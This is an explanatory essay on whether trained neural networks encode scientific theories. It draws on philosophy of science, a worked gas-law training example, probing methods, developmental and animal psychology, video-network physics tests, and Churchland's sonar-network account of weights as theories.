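# Do trained neural networks encode theories of the world?

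## Theories, laws, models and trained networks

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer sets by comparing the function's outputs with data. Scientists and companies use such networks to forecast the weather, predict the shapes of proteins and produce text. The builders often put in little of the relevant science or grammar. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* describes an early example from 2021, in which Weyn and colleagues trained networks to predict four variables, including the air temperature two metres above the ground, over a global grid. The networks received earlier values of the same variables and some data on terrain and sunlight, and were built with almost no meteorology. Their forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading conventional model, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

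Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether a trained neural network has learned a theory. Accurate prediction cannot settle the question. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a network may predict well because it has picked up a real causal structure, captured a stable correlation that nobody can explain, or exploited an accident of its training data. Telling these cases apart requires an idea of what a theory is and a way to examine the network.

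### Law, theory and model in the case of a gas

The pressure P, volume V and absolute temperature T of a gas in a closed container approximately obey the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, where n is the amount of gas and R is a constant. A law in this sense is a general relation among quantities that also holds for cases that have not occurred. The ideal gas law gives the pressure the gas would have if the container were fifty degrees hotter, even if nobody ever heats it, but it does not explain why the pressure would rise.

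Kinetic theory explains the ideal gas law. It treats a gas as moving molecules and pressure as the effect of their impacts on the walls of the container. A molecule of mass m that crosses a cubic box of side L at speed v reverses its momentum at the far wall, a change of 2mv, and hits that wall again after a time 2L/v. The average force on the wall is therefore mv²/L. Adding the forces from N molecules, dividing by the area of the wall, and allowing for equal motion in all three directions shows that PV equals two thirds of N times the mean kinetic energy of a molecule. The further claim that temperature is proportional to this mean energy then gives PV = nRT. Kinetic theory also explains how fast a smell crosses a room and how much heat a gas absorbs as it warms. This breadth is typical of a theory, which is a connected set of general claims, often about things that nobody observes directly,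 that predicts and explains many kinds of evidence.

A scientific model is a simplified stand-in for a real system, which scientists use to draw conclusions about it. The textbook model of a gas is a collection of colliding billiard balls, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the ping-pong balls blown around in some lottery machines as a visible example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* distinguishes properties that the balls share with molecules, such as mass, from those that molecules lack, such as colour. It may not yet be known whether other properties are shared, and these can suggest new research. In the simplest version, the balls have no size and do not attract one another. This is false of every real gas, and PV = nRT departs from measurements when a gas is dense or very cold.

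AI researchers use the word "model" differently, usually to mean just the trained network, whether or not it represents anything. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) warns that this causes confusion, so "network" is the safer word.

### Three accounts of what a theory is

The syntactic view grew out of the Vienna Circle and logical empiricism. It holds that a theory is a set of sentences in a formal language: axioms and laws, whatever follows from them by logic, and correspondence rules that tie theoretical terms to things people can measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Structure of Scientific Theories* (2015) gives examples of correspondence rules for the gas law. One equates V with the product of a glass container's measured length, width and height, and another equates T with the reading on a reliable thermometer.

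On a strict reading, the syntactic view excludes networks, because a network consists of numbers and nothing follows logically from a number. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the view implies that whatever nobody can reconstruct as axioms is not theoretical. But a theory need not already be written as axioms to meet this condition. *What's wrong with the semantic conception of scientific theories* quotes Carl Hempel, a leading logical empiricist, who meant the axiomatic form as a "schematic explication" of certain logical features of theories. Working scientists seldom write their theories that way either. The question is therefore whether somebody could restate what a network has learned in general sentences that have logical consequences. Listing every weight and every step of arithmetic would be an easy way to do this, but the list would describe a machine and make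 no claims about gases. A defender of the syntactic view has to ask for a manageable number of general sentences, in terms that refer to gases, from which the network's predictions follow.

The view also has a strict conception of laws. Craver (2002), in *Structures of Scientific Theories*, lists the usual conditions: a law statement must be true without exception, universal, and unlimited in scope. The ideal gas law is textbook physics but fails the first condition, so it would be odd to require a network to meet it.

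The semantic view became the leading account of theories after the 1960s. It holds that a theory is a family of mathematical structures, called models, which textbook sentences describe. One version uses a state space, in which each point represents a possible state of a system. For a fixed amount of gas, the axes are pressure, volume and temperature, and the gas law defines a curved surface of permitted combinations. Craver reports that this kind of law is called a "law of coexistence", in contrast to Newton's laws of motion, which determine a system's path through its state space over time.

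A trained network fits this picture easily. A network that takes a temperature and a volume and returns a pressure also defines a surface in the space. If that surface coincides with the gas law's, the network seems to have the structure that the semantic view requires, even though it contains no sentences. This idea is close to the philosopher Paul Churchland's claim that a network's weights are its theory.

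A printed table of pressures would also qualify on these terms, though, because it marks out the same surface. A structure also doesn't determine what it describes, since a swinging pendulum and an oscillating electric circuit obey the same equation. *What's wrong with the semantic conception of scientific theories* points out that a collection of structures is neither true nor false, so a theory must also include a claim that the structures stand in some relation to the world. Weights contain no such claim, and the question of whether a user has to add it comes up again with language models. A surface of pressures matches at most a law. To match kinetic theory, a network would need inner quantities that behave like molecular speeds or mean energies, and it would have to use them for diffusion and heat as well as for pressure.

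The same paper argues that the syntactic and semantic views differ less than their defenders suppose, since each can pick out the same theories. If that is right, a network's lack of sentences can hardly be enough to show that it encodes a theory on the semantic view but not on the syntactic view. The opposite verdicts seem to come from reading the syntactic view strictly and the semantic view loosely.

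On the pragmatic view, a theory includes the practices, purposes and tools of the people who work with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Suárez and Cartwright, who find theoretical knowledge in "machines, techniques, experiments and applications" as well as in words and formulae. Craver gives the example of the theory of how sodium channels open in nerve cells, which scientists present in protein images, circuit diagrams, graphs and cartoons, none of which shows the whole theory. A network could be part of a theory in the same way, provided scientists know what it is for and where it applies. Similarly, Kieval (2026) argues in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* that a network represents its subject scientifically only if its builders have used knowledge of that subject to restrict what the network can learn. The pragmatic view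 is probably the easiest for a network to satisfy, but it helps least in finding out what training has put into the weights, because whether a network qualifies depends so much on the people who build and use it.

### How training works

*Emergent weight morphologies in deep neural networks* (2025) describes the simplest deep networks as layers of units connected to the units of neighbouring layers. Each connection multiplies the number passing through it by a weight. A unit adds up what arrives and usually applies a nonlinear function to the total, for instance by replacing negative values with zero. The numbers that the units produce are called activations, and they change from input to input. Training searches for weights that make the prediction error small, and the weights stay fixed once it ends.

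The smallest possible network has one input, one weight and one output. Suppose the gas in a sealed one-litre flask has a pressure of 1.5 atmospheres at 300 kelvin and 2 atmospheres at 400 kelvin. The input x is the temperature in hundreds of kelvin, the output is w × x, and the weight w starts at 0.1.

- For x = 3 the output is 0.3, which is 1.2 too low. Training measures the error by its square, (wx − P)², whose slope with respect to w is 2(wx − P)x. Here that is 2 × (−1.2) × 3 = −7.2. The computer moves the weight a small step against the slope. With a step size of 0.05 it adds 0.36, and w becomes 0.46.
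- For x = 4 the output is now 1.84, which is 0.16 too low. The slope is −1.28, and w becomes 0.524.

Another pass through the two readings brings w to 0.4986. The largest networks learn by versions of the same procedure, with billions of weights changing at once.

Low error on the training data proves little, since a network with enough weights can store the answers. Researchers therefore test it on data they kept out of training. At 350 kelvin the flask network returns 1.745 atmospheres, and the true value is 1.75. At 500 kelvin, well outside the training range, it returns 2.493 against a true 2.5. Moving the same gas into a two-litre flask at 300 kelvin lowers the pressure to 0.75, but the network still returns about 1.5, because its weight is close to nR/V for one flask and it has no variable for volume. A narrow rule like this, which gives right answers for some inputs without expressing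 the general principle, is called a heuristic.

A bigger network with volume as a second input, trained on flasks of between one and two litres, would do better, within limits. *On the evolution of the concept of probability* (2026) describes a trained deep network as a "piecewise-affine mapping", meaning one made of flat pieces joined together. With enough pieces, it can match the curve of pressure against volume to any desired accuracy between one and two litres. Past two litres, the last piece continues in a straight line. If that piece follows the curve closely near two litres, then at 300 kelvin it reaches zero pressure at about four litres, where the real gas still has 0.375 atmospheres, and beyond that the network predicts negative pressures. The straight continuation and the true curve fit the training data equally well. A learner's inductive bias is the kind of rule it tends to settle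 on when several fit the data.

### Looking inside

Researchers have three main ways of finding out what a network has learned beyond its test score. The most common is the probe, a small separate model trained to read some quantity from the network's activations. Suppose the flask network has two inner units. Unit A computes half the temperature input, and unit B copies the volume of the flask. The weight to the output is 1 from A and 0 from B. A probe on unit B will recover the volume perfectly for any flask, even though the volume has no effect on the network's predictions.

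A probe can also mislead by doing a calculation that the network does not. A flexible probe that receives both units could learn to divide one by the other and give the correct pressure in every flask, even though the network never divides by volume. *DirectProbe* (2021) adds that what a probe reveals depends on how it is trained, including the starting values of the probe's own weights. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) concludes that what follows from a probe's success is "less obvious" than the success itself.

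An intervention goes further, because the researcher deliberately changes activations or weights and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Changing unit B from 1 to 2 leaves the output unchanged. Changing unit A from 1.5 to 2, its value at 400 kelvin, raises the output to 2 atmospheres even though the gas is still at 300 kelvin. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt three conditions from Harding for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and it must be possible to make the activations misrepresent the property, as in the change to unit A. Unit B meets only the first condition.

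*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the condition about misrepresentation from the list, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls it redundant for its own purposes. Both keep the condition about use, which a probe alone cannot establish. Kieval objects more fundamentally that probes and interventions explain the network but need not give anyone a usable account of what it predicts. That is a fair objection for a scientist who hopes to learn about gases from a network, but it matters less when the question is what the network itself has learned.

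Interventions show only what happens for the inputs and changes that researchers have tried, and a forced change can produce combinations of activations that no real input would cause.

Symbolic regression is an automated search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. A typical program combines variables, constants and operations such as division into candidate formulas, scores each for error and length, and varies the better ones to make new candidates. Researchers can run it on a network's inputs and outputs or on the activations of one inner part. A successful search produces a general statement that people can read and reason from, like the sentences of the syntactic view.

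Part of that statement may come from the search program rather than the network. For the network that learned from flasks of one to two litres, a search over its outputs in that range might well return P = 0.5x/V, which is the gas law for this sample of gas. The formula is still right at ten litres, where the network is wrong, because the search program preferred short formulas. The network's training did not supply that preference. Curve fitting in science has always required a similar choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* notes that data do not dictate the form of the curve that scientists draw through them.

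### Three questions for every case

The same three questions apply to planets, proteins, board games and language.

What does the network represent? Probes turn up candidates, and interventions show which of them the output depends on.

One test is whether the network's internal causal structure matches that of the law or rule. For the gas, one activation would represent temperature and another volume, and doubling the represented volume would halve the output at any temperature. A network that stored a table of answers could match the law's predictions but fail this test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the network's internal steps.

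Whether what the network learned carries over to new questions depends a good deal on what counts as new. A temperature of 350 kelvin and the two-litre flask were both new to the one-weight network, but only the flask required something it had not already learned from its two readings. Even a network that handled every flask would have learned only a law. To have learned kinetic theory, it would have to apply what it learned about pressure to a different kind of evidence, such as the speed at which one gas spreads through another.

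## Infants, apes and video networks: what it takes to have a theory

By the 1980s some developmental psychologists were describing what young children know about objects, animals and other people as a set of theories. Infants, like networks, can't write down axioms, so anyone who makes this claim needs a definition of a theory that doesn't require it to be stated in sentences.

### Gopnik's criteria

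In *The Scientist as Child*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik (1996) listed features of theories that most accounts of science accept. She expects some scientific theories to lack some of these features. Many of her examples come from tests of what children understand about minds. In one test, a boy sees his mother put chocolate in a green cupboard, and somebody moves it to a blue cupboard while he is out of the room. Four-year-olds predict that he will look in the green cupboard, but young three-year-olds expect him to go to the blue one, where the chocolate is.

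Five of the features concern structure. A theory's terms are abstract, in that they are not the terms used to describe the evidence. A four-year-old can see a boy walk to a cupboard but cannot see his beliefs. The terms are also coherent, because laws connect them. Seeing leads to belief, and belief and desire lead to action, so the child can predict where the boy will look, what he will say and how he will feel. The laws are usually causal. In physics, the mass of one object causes others to move towards it, and in the child's theory, the boy opens the cupboard because he wants the chocolate and thinks it is there. A theory also commits its holder to claims about what exists, and children of this age explicitly distinguish thoughts from physical things. Finally, a theory supports counterfactuals. The gas law predicts what would happen if a container were heated, even if nobody heats it,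 and four-year-olds can say how the boy would feel if things were different.

Gopnik adds three things that people can do with a theory. They can predict events unlike the ones that led them to it. For example, a four-year-old who has never seen a sponge that looks like a rock can still predict what another child will take it for. They can interpret evidence, and people with different theories will interpret it differently. Three-year-olds who open a candy box and find pencils inside insist afterwards that they knew about the pencils all along. People can also use a theory to explain events. When asked how the boy knew where the chocolate was, a four-year-old answers that the boy saw his mother put it there.

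The last feature of a theory is that people revise it in response to counterevidence, though seldom at once. They tend to dismiss the evidence first, then add special-purpose assumptions to the theory, and they give it up only when they have an alternative. They often go through periods of intense experimenting during the change. In one study that Gopnik describes, Slaughter spent two weeks giving three-and-a-half-year-olds evidence against their view of the mind. The children got better at predicting false beliefs and at the related problem of where people get their information.

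The evidence is weaker for infants. Gopnik admits that it shows prediction, interpretation and experiment, but no explicit explanation or commitment to what exists. She still concludes that children have theories from birth.

### Theorists without laboratories

One objection to saying that infants have theories is that scientists reflect on theirs, and infants presumably do not. Gopnik replies that most human thinking goes on without awareness, and that scientists are unreliable about how they came to accept their ideas. She grants that reflection may help with certain problems but doubts that it is what makes theorising work. Another objection is that infants lack journals, laboratories and a division of labour. In her view, scientists need these because evidence on their questions is so scarce. A child can learn about space from a mother and some mixing bowls, whereas finding evidence for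 the Higgs boson requires government funding. Kepler and Newton also theorised well in institutions quite unlike today's. If these replies succeed, they also answer the same two objections to saying that networks have theories.

Stich and Nichols (1998) reviewed a book in which Gopnik and Andrew Meltzoff defend the same criteria. Their review, *Theory Theory To The Max*, objects that a rival account fits the evidence equally well. On that account, infants rely on modules, specialised systems that evolved and that experience only switches on. Newly hatched goslings, for example, follow the first medium-sized moving animal they see and treat it as their mother without weighing evidence. A module could contain abstract, coherent and causal representations and produce predictions from them, so finding such representations in an infant cannot show that the infant formed them as a scientist would.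 Evidence about how the representations change might show this, but Gopnik and Meltzoff concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that the infant's observations drive the changes.

Infants' search errors can be explained with or without a theory. If an adult hides a toy several times under cloth A and then, in full view, under cloth B, infants between nine and twelve months often keep searching under A. Gopnik and Meltzoff think the infant has added a special-purpose hypothesis to an early theory of objects, namely that a thing will be where it appeared before. Stich and Nichols mention another explanation, that the brain areas for planning actions and suppressing competing ones are still maturing. Rhesus monkeys go through the same changes at two to four months, and few people would credit them with special-purpose hypotheses.

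Gopnik and Meltzoff proposed an experiment that would be decisive in principle: raise children in a universe with different laws and see whether they learn about that universe or ours. Stich and Nichols reply that it could not refute the rival, modular account. A module with just 15 switches of three positions each could produce more than 14 million different bodies of knowledge, so a defender of modules could accommodate any result. The problem is easier with networks, because researchers know a network's starting weights, which are usually random, and can train copies of it on simulated worlds with different laws. It is still unclear how much of the result comes from the network's design and how much from the data.

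In *The theory theory thrice over*, Bishop and Downes (2002) criticise the scientist side of the comparison between children and scientists. "Science" could refer to individual scientists, to an idealised scientist with unlimited time and brainpower, or to the scientific community. Individual scientists rarely go through Gopnik's whole sequence of change, because they divide the work. One person collects the evidence that doesn't fit the old theory and another, often a newcomer to the field, proposes the new one. Most scientists never propose a theory at all. The idealised scientist is a philosopher's invention, so a comparison with one is not an empirical claim. Bishop and Downes doubt that comparing a child with the scientific community even makes sense.

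They criticize the account of change but allow that a weaker claim about structure and function may be true. It seems right to separate the two claims for networks as well, because a physicist who learned relativity from a textbook has the theory even if she has never revised one.

### Chimpanzees and weight

The comparative psychologist Daniel Povinelli came to think that chimpanzees have no theories about the physical world. *A skeptic's progress* (2002), a review of his book *Folk Physics for Apes*, describes five years of work with seven chimpanzees in 27 experiments. The animals were very quick to associate a tool's visible features with its uses, but seemed not to understand forces and other invisible causes. A later book, *World without Weight*, added more than thirty experiments on weight. Weight makes a good test because one idea explains several effects that look quite different: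 a stone is hard to lift, tips a balance and knocks over whatever it hits.

*In Search of Balance*, by the philosopher Cameron Buckner, reviews the experiments. The chimpanzees learned to sort objects by the effort of lifting them. When they had to choose the "light" or "heavy" bin before lifting, they did no better than chance, and only three later managed it, with colour cues. They could also learn to send a heavy ball rather than a light one down a ramp to dislodge an apple. But they learned such tasks slowly, or failed when the experimenters varied them, for instance by hiding the collision behind a screen. Povinelli concluded that the animals knew a good deal about how heavy things look and feel but had no general idea of weight. Children seem to acquire one fairly early. *Preschool physics* (Wang, Williamson and Meltzoff, 2018) reports that four- and five-year-olds beat chance on all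 three of its weight tasks, which involved displacing an object, using a balance scale and building a tower.

The sharpest dispute is about experiments using a balance beam with a cup at each end. Hanus and Call hid food in one cup, and their chimpanzees went to the lower cup on the first trial, apparently inferring that the food had weighed it down. Povinelli suspected that chimpanzees simply look for food below where someone let go of it. He put a grape in one cup and a lead weight in the other. His chimpanzees kept choosing the lower cup for sixteen trials, although they found only lead there.

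Buckner thinks this result is ambiguous. Until then the animals had encountered only one filled cup at a time, so they may have understood something about weight without realising that the beam now held two objects. Hanus and Call had also run a control in which the experimenter pushed the beam down by hand, and their chimpanzees then showed no preference for the lower cup. A simple attraction to whatever moves downwards would not explain that. Povinelli replies that the experimenter waited four seconds before pushing, too long for an animal to perceive a causal connection. More broadly, Buckner objects that Povinelli demands a completely general concept of weight, which even adult humans may only approximate.

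Povinelli and Dunphy-Lelii tested more directly whether chimpanzees seek explanations, in an experiment described by Völter, Lambert and Huber (2020) in *Do Nonhumans Seek Explanations?* They spent six months training chimpanzees to stand a block upright, then secretly swapped it for an identical-looking block that could not stand. The chimpanzees did not examine the new block. Of 18 five-year-old children who did the same task, 61% inspected the bottom of the block, and two asked why it would not stand. But the experimenters had told the children the goal in words, whereas the chimpanzees had learned a movement that earned them food. Völter and colleagues suggest that the chimpanzees may therefore have blamed their own movements rather than the block. The chimpanzees had also met other sham blocks in an earlier experiment, which they explored about as much as children did, so such blocks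 may no longer have been novel to them.

Povinelli (2020), in *Can Comparative Psychology Crack its Toughest Nut?*, now thinks that experiments of this kind cannot reveal higher-order reasoning. An animal in an experiment always responds to something it can perceive, and a sufficiently flexible rule about perceptible things can always explain what it does. The argument also applies to any test that uses only a network's inputs and outputs. But researchers can also intervene on a network's activations.

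### Surprise in infants

Psychologists cannot ask an infant for a prediction, so they look for signs of surprise. In a violation-of-expectation test, they show the infant two scenes that differ in one respect. For example, a ball might roll behind a screen in both scenes but come out the other side in only one. If infants look longer at the impossible scene, where the ball never reappears, psychologists take this as a sign that the infants expected the ball to go on existing. Infants might also look longer at a scene because it is more visually interesting, so experimenters reduce this risk by first letting them get used to the display.

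It is harder to establish exactly what the infant or animal expected. Cacchione and Krist (2004), in *Recognizing impossible object relations*, showed chimpanzees videos in which one object had adequate or inadequate support from another. Looking times suggested that the animals considered the amount of contact between the objects but not the type. They were responding to impossible events with a heuristic that would fail whenever an object had plenty of contact of the wrong type.

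Infants' actions after a surprise are more informative than their looking time alone. In one experiment that Völter and colleagues describe, infants under a year old saw a toy car pass over the edge of a surface without falling, or apparently pass through a solid wall. Those who had seen it float were more likely to drop the car afterwards, and those who had seen it go through the wall were more likely to bang it. These are sensible ways to test whether the car falls and whether it is solid, and they come close to the experimenting on Gopnik's list.

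### A surprise score for video networks

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, gave the infants' test to V-JEPA, a video network from Meta. Its encoder turns video into activations, and its predictor uses the activations for a partly masked video to estimate the activations for the masked part. Because the network predicts activations and not pixels, it can ignore unpredictable details such as the exact flicker of leaves. Its training videos showed activities such as cooking and sport, and nobody labelled any event as possible or impossible.

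The researchers gave V-JEPA the opening frames of a clip, had it predict the activations for the next frames, and measured how far its predictions were from the activations that the real frames produced. This distance is the surprise score. In each pair of clips, the network was right if the impossible clip had the higher score, so guessing would give 50%. V-JEPA got 98% on a benchmark called IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. Untrained copies, a network that predicted pixels, and two language models with video input (Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro) were all close to chance. Newer models have since replaced both language models.

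The researchers chose the length of the opening for each property to get the best score, which probably inflates the results a little. They did the same for the untrained networks, though, and the gap remained large. On IntPhys, smaller versions of V-JEPA averaged about 86% for object permanence, the principle that hidden things continue to exist, against 51% for untrained networks. A version trained on only 128 hours of different videos still scored over 70% on every property the researchers considered. Garrido and colleagues see this as evidence against the view that a learner needs innate knowledge of objects. The results show that a network can pass these tests without such knowledge, but they leave open how infants do it.

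A network can give the impossible clip a higher total score without reacting to the impossible event. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked the place and time of each violation and measured the prediction error there. They trained one V-JEPA network on recordings from cameras worn by small children, and its local and overall scores differed on which clip was impossible in 43 of 150 pairs. In 19 of these, only the overall score was right, so the network had passed because of errors elsewhere in the picture. The results from this network are weak evidence, since its overall score was right on only 66 of the 150 pairs. A much larger V-JEPA network, similar to the one that scored 98%, improved from about 68% to 73% on continuity of motion when Xu and Cai counted only the local error. A network trained on another set of children's recordings fell from about 80% to 54%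 on the same property. The size of the problem evidently depends on the network, and it cannot be measured from the total score alone.

### What the score leaves out

Among Gopnik's criteria, a surprise score bears most directly on prediction. V-JEPA learned from ordinary videos and coped with artificial scenes in which objects vanish, so its expectations carried over to somewhat different evidence. The score bears only weakly on commitment about what exists, because Gopnik's test is whether a violation seems impossible and not merely surprising. Prediction error is a single number, and it can be high for events that are just rare or hard to predict. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that its network had higher errors when objects in three simulated environments suddenly jumped to a random place than when they did not. This shows that the jumps were unexpected, but to show that the network treats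 them as impossible, researchers would have to compare them with events that are equally rare but allowed.

Coherence has to be judged by comparing results across tests, and V-JEPA does less well on that measure. It beat untrained networks on gravity in GRASP (75% against 55%) but not in InfLevel, where the answer depends on something shown earlier in the clip. It showed no significant gain on solidity or collisions in either test. Someone with a theory of solid objects would connect solidity and collisions, since a ball that cannot pass through a wall has to stop or bounce. V-JEPA's best result on GRASP was 98% for support, and even that might rest on a rule about amount of contact, like the one chimpanzees use.

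The score doesn't measure explanation or how the network interprets ambiguous evidence. It also doesn't show whether some activations stand for hidden objects and cause the predictions in the way a theory describes, which would take probes and interventions to test.

Video generators allow a stricter test of prediction because they have to produce the motion themselves. *How far is video generation from world model* (Kang et al., 2024) tested whether they learn general laws of motion. The generators did well on cases like those in training. According to *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), larger networks still failed at basic mechanics outside that range and imitated the nearest training example. A generator trained only on slow balls would tend to slow down a fast one, whereas a law of motion covers both. Such a generator would also fail Gopnik's requirement that a theory support counterfactuals,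 since its predictions depend on which cases were in its training data.

Two papers from 2026 complicate the picture. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* found that the inner states of video generators carry a readable signal of whether a scene is physically plausible, even when the videos they produce break the same laws. As with the flask network's copy of the volume, this information evidently does not control the output well enough to prevent the mistake. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* adapted six generators to videos of a hanging object during an earthquake, without building any physics into the training. The generators learned a law governing the object's response to the shaking, but could not make it swing properly from a single starting frame. This may be partly because a single frame shows where an object is but not how fast it is moving.

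*Apple-π* (2026) comes closest to testing coherence. Its video networks generally did worse when several laws applied in sequence than on cases that involved only gravity, momentum or inertia. When a falling ball hits another, for example, it enters the collision with the speed it gained from gravity. The networks often failed to carry such quantities over from one stage to the next. They may have learned something about each kind of motion without learning the connections between them that a theory requires.

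Infants and V-JEPA also differ in how they respond to counterevidence. An infant who sees a car go through a wall picks up the car and bangs it. V-JEPA cannot act on anything, and now that its training is over, showing it the same clip again would produce the same error. Networks do change in response to errors during training, usually gradually, though one trained on a kind of clock arithmetic switched quite suddenly from memorised answers to a rule.

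## A sonar network and Churchland's claim that weights are theories

Paul Churchland's claim that a network's weights are its theory dates from the late 1980s, when networks were tiny compared with V-JEPA. One of his main examples was a network that had learned to tell mines from rocks by their sonar echoes, which are similar when the mine and rock have roughly the same shape. R. Paul Gorman and Terrence Sejnowski published a study of the network in 1988.

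### Mines and rocks

*Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks*, the documentation for the public version of the data, describes 208 echoes, 111 from a metal cylinder and 97 from rocks, taken from many angles. Each echo was represented by 60 numbers between 0 and 1, each giving the energy in one frequency band over a short period. The network had 60 input units, one for each number, and two output units, one for "cylinder" and one for "rock". Gorman and Sejnowski put a layer of up to 24 hidden units between the input and output units. A network with 12 hidden units has 744 connections. Its weights started as random values between −0.3 and 0.3, and training went through the echoes 300 times.

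Gorman and Sejnowski first divided the echoes at random, training on 192 and testing on the other 16. The network with 12 hidden units got 84.7% of the test echoes right on average. Some divisions gave poor results, presumably because the test echoes came from angles that were rare in training. When they balanced the angles between the training and test sets, the score rose to 90.4%, even though the network trained on only 104 echoes. A network with no hidden layer scored 73.1% on that division. Three trained people scored between 88% and 97% on echoes from the same collection, but they may have used information that was missing from the 60 numbers.

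The network with two hidden units, which scored 85.7% on the balanced test, is the easiest to picture. Each echo produces two activations, which can be plotted as a point in a square. With the random starting weights, the points for mines and rocks are mixed together. Each change to the weights moves the points a little, until most of the mines lie in one part of the square and most of the rocks in another. Suppose the mines cluster around (0.9, 0.2) and the rocks around (0.2, 0.8). A new echo that lands at (0.7, 0.3) is 0.22 from the centre of the mines and 0.71 from the centre of the rocks, so the network will probably call it a mine. The weights leading to the output units define a straight line that separates the "cylinder" side of the square from the "rock" side. With 12 hidden units, the square becomes a 12-dimensional space and the line becomes a flat boundary through it.

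### Weights, prototypes and maps

Churchland presented his account in an article, *On the nature of theories* (1989), and in a book of the same year, *A Neurocomputational Perspective*. In *Brainwork*, a review of the book, McCauley (1993) explains that Churchland thought philosophers had paid too much attention to knowledge that people can put into sentences. Such knowledge leaves out most skills and everything that animals and infants know. In Churchland's view, all of these, like science, rely on a brain whose connections have particular strengths, or weights. He held that having a theory means having a particular setting of weights, and that learning one means changing them.

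Churchland identified the theory with the weights rather than with the division of the activation space because two networks with almost the same division may react differently to new kinds of input and learn different things from them. Knowing how a network divides its space is enough to predict what it will do in the short term, but one needs the weights to predict how that division will change.

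Churchland called the typical pattern of activations at the centre of a region a prototype, and he based his account of explanation on prototypes. A biologist who recognises some squiggles under a microscope as mitochondrial DNA understands at once why they play no central role in meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. Churchland held that explaining, classifying and perceiving are "essentially the same kind of computational achievement", namely the activation of a prototype. On this view, a scientific revolution often applies an old prototype to new material. Christiaan Huygens already understood sound as waves, and he arrived at his wave theory of light by seeing light in the same way. McCauley objects that Churchland describes this achievement without explaining how anyone manages it, such as what led Huygens to think of light in terms of sound.

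Churchland also noted that a network with more hidden units than it needs can fit its training examples with a series of ad hoc solutions, which then fail on new examples. He took this as evidence that simplicity makes theories better as knowledge, not just more elegant. The sonar results give this only weak support. Doubling the hidden layer from 12 units to 24 lowered the score on the balanced test from 90.4% to 89.2%, a drop smaller than the typical variation between runs. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, points out that much larger networks sometimes do better on new data than smaller ones, an effect known as double descent.

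By the time of *Plato's Camera* (2012), Churchland was describing what a network knows as a map. The philosopher Matthew Brown, whose dissertation Churchland supervised, summarises this view in *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now*, a 2026 post on the Blog of the APA. The map has as many dimensions as the layer has units, and similar things lie close together on it. A network that has learned to classify faces as male or female has one region for each, with typical faces near the middle, exaggerated ones at the far ends and ambiguous ones along the border. If the training faces were representative, the arrangement matches real similarities among human faces. The network can also place a blurred or partly hidden face correctly. Churchland called this vector completion and regarded it as a basic form of inference.

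Unlike a bare list of weights, a map can be accurate or inaccurate. A map also makes it easier to see how two people could share a theory. McCauley finds this idea already in the 1989 book, where Churchland concedes that people react alike because their activation spaces are divided similarly, even though their connections differ in detail.

### When two networks hold the same theory

Churchland needed that concession because networks with different weights can behave identically. Swapping two of the sonar network's 12 hidden units, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the output for any possible echo. The 12 units can be ordered in 479,001,600 ways, and it would be absurd to count each as a different theory of mines. Networks that start from different random weights usually differ in less trivial ways as well, and may still classify almost every echo alike.

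Maps do not obviously do better. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued in 1992 that Churchland had only said when two concepts are similar within one space. To compare concepts across two people or two networks, we must first know that they have the same space, which seems to require that its dimensions mean the same thing in both. But the account was supposed to explain sameness of meaning. A sonar network with 12 hidden units and another with 24 don't even have the same number of dimensions.

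Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that it is enough to compare distances, without matching dimensions. Their method gives both networks the same inputs, measures how far apart each pair of inputs lies in each network's hidden layer, and calculates the correlation between the two lists of distances. If the distances between three echoes are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 in one network and 0.2, 1.6 and 1.8 in the other, the correlation is 1, because the second arrangement is the first at twice the size. Rotating or reflecting an arrangement doesn't change the correlation, and the networks can have different numbers of hidden units.

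They tried this on networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Some networks received the strength of the light at 12 wavelengths as decimal numbers. Others received the same readings in binary code or as a smooth bump of activity across several units. Another code left out the light readings and gave only the sample's number in the list, so that sample 345 became 0.3, 0.4, 0.5. Networks could learn from this code too, because the list was in order of colour. Laakso and Cottrell thought of the codes as the senses of different species.

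Networks with the same code but different starting weights had correlations above 0.87. Networks with different codes for the light had correlations above 0.8, and the list-number networks matched the others somewhat less well. In a second experiment, networks with 3 to 10 hidden units had an average correlation of 0.934 with others that used the same code. But the correlation between networks that received the light and networks that received list numbers was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell think shorter training was the likely reason.

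The experiments show that different weights, and different numbers of units, can produce nearly the same map. They are weaker evidence that different senses can, because the three codes for light were already similar before any learning, with correlations of about 0.6 to nearly 1 between the inputs. Some agreement was also to be expected because all the networks learned the same five labels, which pushes samples of one colour together and samples of different colours apart. The codes that really differed gave the figure of 0.3. If two theories are the same when their maps are similar, networks can learn the same colour categories and still encode rather different theories of colour.

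Churchland called the method "a decisive answer" to the objection. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that it answers a different question. Each dimension of a hidden layer is the activity of one unit, while the dimensions that matter for meaning are properties, such as hardness or weight. Suppose two people both think of rocks as hard, heavy and dark, but one of them also thinks that rocks are more alive than turtles. Their ideas of a rock match on every dimension they share, but it seems wrong to call them the same idea. On this view, Laakso and Cottrell have shown how creatures with different numbers of neurons could be in similar brain states, but not how people with different beliefs could mean similar things.

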